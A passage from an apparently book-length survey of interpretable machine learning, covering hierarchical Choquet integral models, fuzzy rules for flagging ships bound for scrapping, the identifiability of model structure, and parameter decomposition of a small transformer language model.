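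The connections between modules follow the tree. The car model has six utility modules and four Choquet modules, with the comfort module feeding the technical-quality module and so on up to the root. Training adjusts all ten modules together by back-propagation, the standard method for working out how each parameter affects the final error. The training examples can be items with class labels, items with scores, or pairs in which an expert prefers one item to the other. For pairs, training penalizes the model unless the preferred item scores higher by a set margin.

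The examples contain only final verdicts, so the comfort module has no comfort labels to learn from. The constraints guarantee that its output rises with its inputs, but not that a score of 0.5 matches what anyone would call moderate comfort.

The experiments were small, with 4 to 15 inputs, at most 1,728 examples and less than five minutes of training each. Trees did better than flat models where experts had supplied the tree, but not always where the researchers had guessed it. The learned weights were stable. In 100 training runs on data about computer processors, none of the 21 parameters had a standard deviation above 0.011. This matters for checking because an expert who has approved a node doesn't want retraining to produce quite different weights. Labreuche adds that, under certain conditions, no other tree of this kind computes the same function.

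### What an expert sees at a node

Labreuche gives formulas for two quantities that summarise a 2-additive node. The importance of input i is

φᵢ = wᵢ + ½ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ + qᵢⱼ),

which counts the input's own weight and half of each interaction it takes part in. In the comfort example, doors have an importance of 0.15, capacity 0.45 and the boot 0.40. The interaction between two inputs is positive when they need each other and negative when either will do. It is +0.3 for capacity and boot, and −0.1 for doors and boot.

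The interaction formula uses the minimum weight if there is one and otherwise the maximum weight with a minus sign. This can mislead if a pair has both weights. Half the minimum plus half the maximum is the average of the two scores, which has no interaction, but the formula would give +0.5. The difference pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ avoids the problem because it is the same however the function is written.

Bresson and colleagues show these quantities in a grid, with importances on the diagonal, interactions elsewhere, and darker squares for larger values. For the cars, safety is the most important input, followed by passenger capacity, and the two interact strongly. This agrees with Bohanec's tables, in which low safety or room for only two people makes a car unacceptable. In the tree, capacity and safety enter at different nodes, so the same effect has to appear as an interaction between comfort and safety.

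### Fuzzy rules for finding ships about to be scrapped

Some experts would rather read rules than weights. *Fuzzy rules* are if-then rules about levels such as "medium" and "high", where a value can belong partly to two levels at once. A 17-year-old ship might count as mostly middle-aged and slightly old, and rules about both levels would then contribute to the answer. The problem is how many rules there are. If a model has N_in inputs with N_mf levels each, and N_out outputs, covering every combination takes

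N_out × N_mf^N_in

rules. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* (2025) applies this formula to a model with 15 inputs, three levels for each and one output, which would need 14,348,907 rules.

The model is for a Dutch government inspectorate that tries to stop shipowners from scrapping ships on open beaches in South Asia. Inspectors contact companies whose ships seem close to the end of their lives, and must be able to explain why they chose each company. The designers worked with people who knew the data and divided the model into seven blocks of rules. Four blocks combine raw measurements into propulsion power, propulsion age, carrying capacity and length. Two more combine these into overall scores for propulsion and size, with gross tonnage as an extra input to size. The last block combines those two scores with the ship's age and type.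 This reduces the model to 507 rules, and seven rules are enough to describe any one decision. The last block has 243 of the rules because there are nine types of ship.

The designers could have reduced the number of rules further by using only two inputs per block, or let a program choose the grouping. They did neither, because they accepted the conclusion of Magdalena, a researcher on fuzzy systems, that a hierarchy makes such a model easier to understand only if the meaning of the intermediate variables guides its design. A block that combined ship type with engine speed would need fewer rules, but no inspector could say what its output meant.

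A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, then set the rules and the boundaries between levels, but it did not preserve the meanings the designers had intended. Under one learned rule, a ship's length is "low" when its overall length is large and its length between perpendiculars, a standard measure of the hull, is medium. Under another, carrying capacity is "low" when deadweight, itself a measure of carrying capacity, is large. "Low length" may have become a signal about scrapping, but an inspector can no longer use it to judge how long the ship is. The designers met Magdalena's condition when they drew the hierarchy, but training undid part of that work.

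The designers compared their model with a small decision tree and with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is much harder to read. About 500 ships a year come up for assessment, and about 50 of them are sent to be scrapped.

| Model | Ships flagged per year | Scrapped ships found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36 | 29 | 0.77 |
| Decision tree, three levels deep | 33 | 17 | 0.40 |
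| Hierarchical fuzzy rules | 280 | 40 | 0.33 |

The fuzzy model finds the most target ships, but it flags more than half of all ships. Picking 280 ships at random would find about 28 target ships. The designers suggest that the model could be worthwhile if the inspectorate had the staff to follow up 280 ships, though the Netherlands has only 20 ship inspectors. The forest could also flag more ships if its users lowered the threshold. It has a much higher average precision, which takes all possible thresholds into account, and even the small decision tree does better than the fuzzy rules on this measure. The comparison does not show how much the hierarchy itself reduced accuracy, because it included no flat fuzzy model and the genetic algorithm may have found poor rules.

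The designers noticed that an input's position seemed to affect its influence. The two most important inputs were age and ship type, which go straight into the last block. The designers had put age there because they already knew it mattered, so its importance is no surprise. Ship type is better evidence of this effect, since it was among the least important inputs to the random forest.

To make a decision easier to explain, they also removed inputs with little measured effect, which cut one list of seven rules to four. The shortened final rule mentions engine power where the original mentions propulsion, so an inspector would read a rule that is not in the model. They did not test any of this on inspectors. In *Towards a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2020) describe measuring the interpretability of such hierarchies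 as an open problem, partly because interpretability depends on the number of layers, the layout and the meaning of the intermediate variables.

### Letting training choose the groups

Someone has to design the tree by hand for all these models, which is harder with a hundred inputs than with six. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) instead forms the groups during training. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to score each image on concepts such as "muzzle", "tail" and "headlight". These scores form a *concept bottleneck*, a layer of named concepts that every prediction has to pass through.

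CLIP's scores for related concepts tend to rise together, so a photograph that shows only a cat's face can still get a high score for "tail". Kazmierczak and colleagues therefore combine related concepts instead of relying on any single score. One layer of 2-additive Choquet integrals turns the concept scores into eight intermediate scores, and a second layer turns those eight into a score for each class. The result is a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree, because every concept can feed all eight intermediate nodes and each of those nodes can feed every class.

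For 226 concepts, each node in the first layer has 226² = 51,076 weights. Nobody could read such a node if the weights were spread evenly, but training concentrates them on a few concepts. Each weight wᵢ comes from an unrestricted parameter θᵢ through a softmax, a function that makes all the weights positive and their sum 1. For a single Choquet layer, the effect of θᵢ on the training loss is

∂Loss/∂θᵢ = (ŷ − y) · wᵢ · (fᵢ − C).

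Here ŷ is the predicted probability of a class, y is 1 if that class is correct and 0 if not, fᵢ is the value of the term that wᵢ multiplies, and C is the output of the integral. Because wᵢ is one of the factors, a tiny weight tends to stay tiny. When the model gives the correct class too low a probability, terms with fᵢ above C gain weight and terms with fᵢ below C lose weight.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tracked some of the weights while training a model to recognise types of place. The concept "train" quickly took a large share of the weight in one node, and "frisbee" did the same in another. Related concepts then gained weight, and unrelated ones fell to almost nothing. Once one concept dominates a node, the node's output stays close to that concept's score. Concepts whose scores rise and fall with it also stay close to the output, so there is little pressure to remove them.

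They compared the model with four other methods, each also limited to eight nodes. They measured concentration with a Gini index, which is near 0 if a node uses all concepts equally and near 1 if it relies on only one.

| Images | Classes | Concepts | Accuracy | Best other accuracy | Concentration | Best other concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, dogs and cars | 3 | 39 | 95.1% | 96.7% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
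| Monuments | 4 | 15 | 68.9% | 58.1% | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Types of place | 6 | 80 | 64.2% | 56.9% | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Birds | 200 | 226 | 34.2% | 35.8% | 0.98 | 0.48 |

The nodes are far more concentrated than those of the other methods on all four collections, but the evidence that they group related concepts is weaker. When the researchers measured how strongly the concepts in a node correlate, the model was clearly best on two collections, level with the best on the types of place, and behind two of the other methods on the monuments. The gradient formula is also a better explanation of why weights concentrate than of why the resulting groups should make sense to a person. Some groups do make sense, such as one node with "ear", "muzzle" and "torso" and another with "bodywork", "license plate" and "engine". But the nodes have no names, and the researchers did not ask people to interpret them.

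Increasing concentration can also reduce accuracy. A setting called the temperature controls how soon the model's predictions become confident, which is when the pressure on the weights fades. On the types of place, raising the temperature from 0.001 to 0.005 increased concentration from 0.38 to 0.69, while accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 64.9%. Raising it further to 0.05 increased concentration to 0.97 but cut accuracy to 51.9%. This loss of accuracy is a measured example of what Helm-Burger called an interpretability tax.

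Because the weights belong to named concepts, a person can remove a concept after training by setting all its weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried this on pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matched the bird, so a model could learn to recognise water instead of the bird. Removing nine background concepts such as "sea" and "trees" raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 46.5% to 68.3%, though the result varied a lot between runs. Someone has to know which concepts to remove. The method also cannot use the absence of a concept as direct evidence, such as a lack of ears as evidence for a car, because no weight can be negative.

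The model has only eight intermediate scores with which to distinguish 200 species of bird. All the other methods also did poorly under this limit, so the narrow layer is probably a bigger cause of the low accuracy than the Choquet integral. In a separate test with different numbers of species, accuracy was 88.5% for 20 species, 76.1% for 50 and 54.6% for all 200. Kazmierczak and colleagues do not explain why the last figure is well above the 34.2% in the main comparison. More nodes might help, but they would give an expert more intermediate scores to interpret. The researchers tried wider layers only on the types of place, where using more than eight nodes did not improve accuracy, so it is unclear how many nodes the birds would need.

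## When a model can be read as only one tree

HINT, the program that rebuilt the car model from its flat table, split the designers' comfort table into two smaller ones. HINT's tree and the designers' tree classify all 1,728 cars the same way. But an expert who had approved every row of the comfort table would find it missing from HINT's tree, which contains a doors-and-capacity score that nobody had checked.

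Claims about the verdicts remain true after this kind of change. If no car with low safety is acceptable in one version, none is acceptable in the other. But a claim about the parts may become false, because it can describe one way of writing the function rather than the function itself. Retraining could then produce different parts with the same overall behaviour. An expert's approval of a part is more useful if the function can be written in only one way.

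### What identifiable means

Statisticians call a class of models *identifiable* if two models in it that compute the same function must have the same parameters. For functions F_θ with parameters θ, this means:

if F_θ(x) = F_θ′(x) for every input x, then θ = θ′.

Labreuche illustrates this with two small classes of functions. Those of the form ax + b are identifiable, because the slope gives a and the intercept gives b. Those of the form abx are not, because a = 3 with b = 4 and a = 6 with b = 2 both give 12x. An expert therefore cannot determine from the function's behavior whether 4 is the right value for b.

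Bresson, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Identifiability of Hierarchical Decision Models*, studied trees of Choquet integrals in which each input enters at exactly one leaf. They first proved that, if the tree is known, the function the model computes determines the weights at every node and the utility function of every input.

The proof starts at the root. If every input below some of the root's children takes its best value and every other input takes its worst, those children score 1 and the rest score 0, so the overall score equals the root's weight for that set of children. Two models that always agree must therefore have the same root weights, given that they share best and worst values, which Bresson and colleagues show separately. The proof then holds all but one child at 0 or 1, in a combination where the remaining child affects the overall score, and varies the inputs below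 that child. The overall score then equals that child's score up to a fixed scale and shift, and because every child's score runs from 0 to 1, both are determined. The same argument applies one level down, and so on to the leaves.

Each input must affect the overall score somewhere. If technical quality did not affect a car's overall score, the comfort node could have any weights. Each utility must also be continuous and run from 0 to 1, or approach those limits. Otherwise, a weight of 0.3 on a utility that reaches 1 could be replaced by a weight of 0.6 on one that reaches only 0.5.

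The proof also assumes that the two models give equal scores, but an expert's preferences between items can't establish that. According to *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016), even unlimited preference data leave the weights far from unique unless the inputs interact enough. The predictions may still be good, but statements about which inputs matter most become meaningless.

The parameters that the function determines are the weights of sets of inputs. The separate minimum and maximum weights in the 2-additive formula are partly redundant. To compare two models, an expert needs to write both in a form that avoids this, such as

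C(a) = Σ_S m(S) · min(aᵢ for i in S),

which uses only minimums and allows negative coefficients m(S). The invented comfort node becomes

0.2 doors + 0.3 capacity + 0.3 boot + 0.3 min(capacity, boot) − 0.1 min(doors, boot).

### When the tree is unique too

Bresson and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the tree is known. They needed two more conditions on the nodes for the function to determine the tree as well.

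One condition is that a node's inputs must all be linked, directly or through other inputs. Two inputs are directly linked when they appear in the same minimum. The comfort node meets this condition because the boot is directly linked to both capacity and doors.

The function ½ min(a₁, a₂) + ½ min(a₃, a₄) fails. Its lines join a₁ to a₂ and a₃ to a₄, but nothing joins the two pairs. A designer can write it as a single node with four inputs, or as three nodes:

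b = min(a₁, a₂), c = min(a₃, a₄), score = ½b + ½c.

For inputs of 0.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, both versions give 0.3, but the three-node version has two intermediate scores for an expert to name and approve, while the single node has none. A weighted average can be read as even more trees, because it has no lines and a designer can group its inputs in any way, so the condition excludes the simplest kind of node. The function ⅓ min(a₁, a₂) + ⅓ min(a₂, a₃) + ⅓ min(a₃, a₄) passes because its overlapping pairs form a chain.

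The other condition requires the formula to have at least two terms, to exclude a node that is a plain minimum. Suppose a₄ = min(a₁, a₂) and the root computes ½a₃ + ½ min(a₃, a₄). The root can absorb the lower node and compute ½a₃ + ½ min(a₁, a₂, a₃). If nodes may only combine inputs in pairs, the root can't take this three-way minimum, but the ambiguity remains because min(min(a₁, a₂), a₃) equals min(a₁, min(a₂, a₃)).

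This condition is too weak as published. A plain maximum satisfies it, because max(a₁, a₂) = a₁ + a₂ − min(a₁, a₂) has three terms. But max(max(a₁, a₂), a₃) is the same function as max(a₁, a₂, a₃), so a tree of plain maximums is not unique, and neither is a tree of plain minimums. The theorem therefore also has to exclude plain maximums and any other node whose output always equals one of its inputs, such as a median.

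These exclusions affect real designs, because a plain minimum is a natural way to reject an item for a single bad score, and a plain average is the obvious choice when inputs don't interact. Experts can still check such nodes, but they should not treat the grouping as a property of the function.

### Finding the tree in the boundaries

Because the weights in a Choquet integral change with the order of its inputs, a tree of these integrals is made of flat pieces that meet at boundaries. The boundaries show which inputs belong together. Bresson and colleagues use a tree with three inputs:

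a₄ = ½a₁ + ½ min(a₁, a₂), a₅ = ½a₃ + ½ min(a₃, a₄).

If a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = 0.4, then a₄ = 0.6. While a₃ is below 0.6, the overall score equals a₃. Above 0.6, the score rises only half as fast as a₃ and also depends on a₁ and a₂. Someone who could test the function without seeing its formula would find this bend at the average of a₁ and a₂, which suggests that the model combines those two inputs before comparing them with a₃.

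Labreuche sets this beside a tree that joins a₂ and a₃ first. If its nodes use the same formulas, the boundaries are as follows.

| Inputs joined first | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| a₁ and a₂ | a₁ = a₂; a₁ = a₃; ½(a₁ + a₂) = a₃ |
| a₂ and a₃ | a₂ = a₃; a₁ = a₂; a₁ = ½(a₂ + a₃) |

Only the last boundary in each row has two inputs on the same side, and the tree joins those two first. Bresson and colleagues prove that, in general, if each boundary is written with positive weights on both sides, the inputs on one side all lie below one child of some node, and those on the other side all lie below a different child of that node.

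Their algorithm rebuilds the tree from the root down. It links any two inputs that appear on the same side of any boundary, and each connected group becomes one child of the root. It then repeats this within each group, using only the boundaries whose inputs all lie in that group. In one of their examples, the boundaries of a four-input model link inputs 1, 2 and 3, while input 4 is always alone on its side. The root therefore has two children, input 4 and a node for the other three. The only boundaries within that group have one input on each side, so the algorithm adds no more links and attaches all three inputs directly to the node.

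Bends in the utility functions also create boundaries, but each of these involves only one input, and the algorithm ignores them. The proof requires every utility function to consist of finitely many smooth pieces. The S-shaped curves in NEUR-HCI, the system that learns the weights inside a given tree, meet this requirement.

### Nearly equal functions and repeated training

The algorithm needs exact boundaries, which nobody has when learning from data. The theorem also requires two models to agree on every possible input, including cars that nobody would build. Bresson and colleagues leave open how close the parameters must be when two functions are close but not identical, and how many examples are needed to learn the tree.

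This gap is serious even in a small example. Suppose one tree joins a₁ with a₂ and a₃ with a₄, while another joins a₁ with a₃ and a₂ with a₄. Every node in both trees adds 99% of the average of its two inputs to 1% of their minimum. These nodes satisfy all the conditions, so the two functions differ and each has only one tree. But each score is at most 0.01 below the plain average of the four inputs and never above it, so the two scores never differ by more than 0.01. With slightly noisy data, choosing between the trees would be close to guessing.

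*Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) distinguishes these two problems. In the abstract sense, two models can be told apart if they answer at least one question differently. More practical definitions limit how many questions it takes to do so.

Identifiability doesn't guarantee that training will find the same weights every time, because each run could stop at a different imperfect solution. In the 100 training runs on processor data, however, the weights varied little. The largest coefficients were about 0.17, with standard deviations below 0.01. Some small coefficients were less certain, such as one with an average of −0.007 and a standard deviation of 0.006, so an expert shouldn't rely on the sign of a weak interaction.

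The 21 coefficients that Bresson and colleagues report for these runs add up to 1, apart from rounding. The coefficients of a single node always add up to 1, whereas those of a tree add up to its number of nodes. The reported coefficients must therefore describe a flat model with six inputs, so they are not evidence about the stability of a tree.

Bresson and colleagues report that, in tests on artificial data, NEUR-HCI exactly recovered the model that had labelled the data. *NN-based Hierarchical Choquet Integrals* (Sebag, 2022) describes further tests, including one in which 50 models were each trained on a separate set of 300 noisy examples. At a noise level of 0.1, the trees had a mean squared error of 0.00044 on noise-free examples, or a typical error of about 0.02. Flat models did slightly worse, at 0.00063. The accuracy is good for so few examples, but these figures measure errors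 in the scores, not in the weights. A person also gives NEUR-HCI its tree, so none of these tests shows that training would find the right one.

### Networks that are not trees

The guarantee also depends on each part passing its output to only one other part. Ovchinnikov (2002), in *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions*, proved that any function made of flat pieces, on a suitable domain, is a maximum of minimums of those pieces. For the three-input tree above, a single minimum is enough:

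a₅ = min( a₃, ½a₁ + ½a₃, ¼a₁ + ¼a₂ + ½a₃ ).

In this layered network, the first layer computes three weighted averages and the second takes the smallest. For inputs of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, the averages are 0.7, 0.75 and 0.65, so the result is 0.65, as in the tree. Weighted averages and minimums are both Choquet integrals, so every node is as readable as before. But one node now averages a₁ with a₃, which neither node of the tree does. An expert could approve every part of the tree without learning anything about the parts of the network, and vice versa.

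The theorem therefore doesn't cover CHOQOLATE, in which every intermediate node takes all the concepts as input. It wouldn't cover the car model either if boot size fed both comfort and price.

Mathematicians have proved some results about the individual weights of ordinary neural networks. Many of these networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. An engineer can swap two units in a layer along with their connections, or double everything going into a unit and halve the weights coming out, without changing what the network computes. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which the function a network computes determines its parameters, apart from such changes. Its proof also uses the boundaries between flat pieces of the function's graph. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*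 (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) gives conditions under which a finite set of inputs is enough to distinguish a network from others with similar parameters. Neither result shows how to group the weights into parts that do separate jobs.

Even when all the weights are known, several accounts of what they do may be equally good. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions and checked every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Many sub-networks reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each could be validly interpreted as several different sequences of logical steps.

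The evidence from language models is more limited. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that explanations are also not unique in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested two-step questions on three small models. For one question, the intermediate step is Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and the final answer is Scar, the villain. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate step to the final answer, such as "Simba" to "Scar".

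Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The table shows the number of questions for which two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preference | Of these, questions where separate subsets also did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

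Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Changing an answer is also a much weaker test than explaining how the model normally reaches it. Still, an expert who found one of these subsets and labelled it "the neurons that get from Simba to Scar" could have found another that fit the label equally well.

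## Grouping the parameters of a trained network

Yavuz looked for groups of neurons because every network already has neurons. The transformer, the usual design for a language model, also has larger units. It reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons that processes one token at a time. Engineers choose these divisions before training, but training can spread a single job across several of them.

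### Why the built-in units are poor parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a four-layer transformer with six heads per layer and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on general text. In one layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and an expert would probably label it the "previous token head". But most other heads in that layer do some of the same work, and this head also attends to punctuation and line breaks. Someone who approved the head under that label would have checked only part of how the layer attends to previous tokens, and would have missed the head's second job.

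Neurons have similar problems. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines a neuron that responds to numbers in Python code. The neuron has only nine nonzero incoming weights, and different weights matter for different inputs, such as one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. It comes from a network trained to be easy to interpret, and neurons in ordinary networks tend to mix functions more.

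One possible explanation is *superposition*. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger one with far fewer connections per neuron. Because the ordinary network has more functions than neurons, it has to spread them across shared neurons. Treating a whole layer as one part keeps each function within it intact, but the layer contains too many functions for anyone to check it as one part.

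### Splitting a network by its answers

The software engineers Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan instead grouped parameters by the network's answers. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (2020), they split each of several networks that classify small images, such as handwritten digits, into one module per class, so one module only has to recognise a 3, for example. Engineers could reuse a module in another network or replace it without retraining, and the recombined modules were at least as accurate on test images as the original networks.

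Modules like these have a clear job and a simple interface, but equal test accuracy does not show that they behave as the original network did. Suppose the original and the modules each classify 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. They might get the same 50 images wrong, or they might each get a different 50 wrong and so disagree about 100 images. An expert who studied the modules might then fail to learn why the original confuses certain 4s with 9s, because the modules might never confuse them.

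Comparing the modules' answers with the original network's, image by image, would be a better test. But even perfect agreement on the test images would not show that the two agree on other images or reach their answers in the same way. To support claims about the original network, a decomposition needs to reproduce its outputs and use the same internal steps.

### Writing a weight matrix as a sum

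*Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to meet this stricter standard. Most of a network's parameters are in weight matrices, each of which turns a list of input values into a list of output values. The method represents each matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, called parameter subcomponents, or "pieces" for short.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with the weight matrix

W = [3 1; 1 3],

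where the semicolon separates the rows. It turns (x₁, x₂) into (3x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 3x₂). Suppose also that only two kinds of input ever occur, multiples of (1, 1) and multiples of (1, −1). The matrix turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into (2, −2). All four weights take part both times, so sorting the weights by the inputs that use them achieves nothing. But the matrix is also a sum:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1].

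The first piece adds the two inputs and sends twice their sum to both outputs. The second sends their difference to the outputs with opposite signs. The difference is zero for (1, 1) and the sum is zero for (1, −1), so only one piece is active for each kind of input, and an expert can describe the layer in two short phrases.

Both pieces are *rank-one* matrices, meaning each has the form uvᵀ for two lists of numbers u and v. Each piece reads from the direction v and writes to the direction u. A decomposition can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate functions in superposition.

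*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method of this kind, which made each piece as large as the network's full set of parameters. For each input, the method kept the pieces that seemed to contribute most to the output. Later that year, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reduced memory use with rank-one pieces and trained a second network to predict which pieces each input needs. Both methods were applied mainly to toy models. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, the first version to decompose the layers of a whole language model.

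### What the pieces have to satisfy

Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements and train the pieces to meet them.

| Requirement | What it means | What training penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | The pieces add up to the original weights | Any difference between the sum and the original |
| Minimality | Each input needs few pieces | High predicted importance |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Removing any combination of unneeded pieces leaves the output the same | Changes in output after random removals and after damaging ones |
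| Simplicity | Each piece does as little as possible | Pieces that many inputs need |

The second network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. Training then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole. If g = 0, m can take any value from 0 to 1, so the model has to give the same output with the piece, without it, or with part of it.

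Apart from some averaging, the quantity that training minimises is

β₁D_worst + β₂D_random + Σ꜀ [β₃s꜀ + β₄s꜀ log₂(1 + s꜀)] + β₅‖Δ‖².

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from the original model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. In the first term, r is set to whatever does the most damage, and in the second it is random. Each s꜀ is the sum of piece c's importance values over a batch of text, with each value raised to a power. Δ is what remains of the original weights after subtracting the pieces, and the βs set how much each term counts.

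The logarithm favors separating unrelated jobs. A piece with s = 8 contributes 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25 to that term, while two pieces with s = 4 each contribute about 19 together. Splitting a piece therefore lowers the penalty if it has been doing two jobs that rarely occur together.

The network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give. That is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. An expert doesn't have to understand this network, because removing pieces of the model tests the network's predictions. But the expert does have to trust that the removals were a hard enough test.

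### Why damaging removals test more than random ones

Suppose someone adds two more pieces to the sum for W, [5 5; 0 0] and its negative. They cancel, so the sum is still correct. For the input (1, 1), one adds 10 to the first output and the other subtracts 10. Removing both changes nothing, so both would pass a test that removes every supposedly unneeded piece at once. But removing just one changes the output from (4, 4) to (14, 4) or (−6, 4). These two pieces, which have nothing to do with how the layer works, therefore fail the requirement that any combination of supposedly unneeded pieces can be removed without changing the output.

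Random removals would probably catch a pair this large. Now suppose there are 100 smaller pairs, and in each pair one piece adds 0.1 and the other subtracts 0.1. If training keeps a random fraction of every piece, most of the errors cancel and the total error is typically about 0.4. But removing only the negative piece of each pair produces an error of 10.

Bushnaq and colleagues search for such combinations with gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the removals to increase the error. When they trained pieces with random removals alone, this search could find combinations that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

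A search with no limits would reject good decompositions too. In a network with superposition, functions that an input doesn't need still add a little noise, which normally cancels out. The search could keep the functions whose noise is positive and remove the rest. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore apply the same removals to every text in a batch, so the search must find flaws that many texts share. They haven't settled how much robustness a decomposition needs, but they suggest considering which removals people would realistically make when studying or editing the model.

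### Results on a small language model

The decomposition covers 24 weight matrices with about 28 million parameters. It leaves out the matrix that converts tokens to and from the model's internal values, which holds more than half of the model's 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were in use after training. On average, the model needs 205 pieces at each token, or 2.1% of those in use.

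Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the pieces reproduce the model by comparing the pieces' error in predicting text with the original model's errors during training. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same error as the pieces.

| Pieces kept | Prediction error | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
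| Needed pieces, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A model that keeps only the needed pieces performs about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. An expert who understood all of those pieces would still miss much of what the model learned in the rest of its training.

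Damaging removals have a much larger effect. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 possible tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. So some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces matter a great deal, although it takes a long search to find them.

The pieces are fairly easy to read. Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several passages that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick out the one that doesn't. Once they ignored very low importance values, their pieces scored about as well as the units of *transcoders*, which are separate networks trained to imitate a model's layers. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they allowed from half to four times as many, while the number of transcoder units grew with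 the number allowed. This suggests that the method is not simply adding pieces because more are allowed.

Another training run would still give the expert different pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues compared pieces from separate runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for pieces that are identical except in size. On average, a piece's closest match in another run scored only 0.28, compared with about 0.01 for untrained pieces. They think there may be many equally good decompositions, which is again the problem of identifiability.

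### One circuit and one edit

A checker would face cases like the text "The princess lost", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues used both random and damaging removals to search for the pieces that matter to this one prediction, and found 150. They then traced the two strongest routes through these pieces. One carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", where the model makes its prediction. Removing the last piece on this route from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other route responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

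Even these routes have untidy interfaces. One piece on the first route responds to women's names and text about women, but also to other contexts, including scientific writing, so the label "female" would describe only part of what it does.

When the researchers left out both the random and the damaging removals, the search returned only six pieces, nearly all of them on the same two routes. These six alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model. But the probability falls below 0.0005 when the other pieces are brought back in amounts chosen by a search for damaging combinations. The six pieces are enough to produce the right word, but they leave out the parts of the model that suppress competing words. The set of 150 gives "her" a probability of 0.443 on the same test, though Bushnaq and colleagues say it is still incomplete.

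For "The prince lost", the model needs 160 pieces to predict "his", and 95 of them also appear at the same positions in the princess circuit. An expert who had already studied that circuit would have 65 more pieces to study because one word changed.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found six pieces that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced the direction that one of these pieces writes to, so that the model completes emoticons with the letter "o", which makes a surprised face. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are a common way to adjust a model by learning a small change to its weights from examples. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. The edit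 shows that a person can use the description of a piece to change the model. It doesn't show how often this would work, because the researchers chose emoticons on the basis that the model had pieces devoted to them.

### From pieces to larger modules

Ten thousand pieces are too many to check comfortably. At ten minutes each, they would take an expert about 1,700 hours, before looking at any connections. A rank-one piece also belongs to a single matrix, while a useful function may need pieces from several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore wrote a clustering method that joins pieces into larger components. It starts with every piece in its own group and merges groups to reduce the cost

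Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + αrᵢ).

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens at which the model needs group i, and rᵢ is roughly the number of pieces in it. The logarithm is the length of the name that identifies a group each time the model uses it, and αrᵢ is the length of the description of its contents. Merging two pieces saves a name whenever the model needs both, but when it needs only one, the description must also include the other.

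For two equally common pieces, merging lowers the cost if

α < ½ log₂ k · c / (1 − c),

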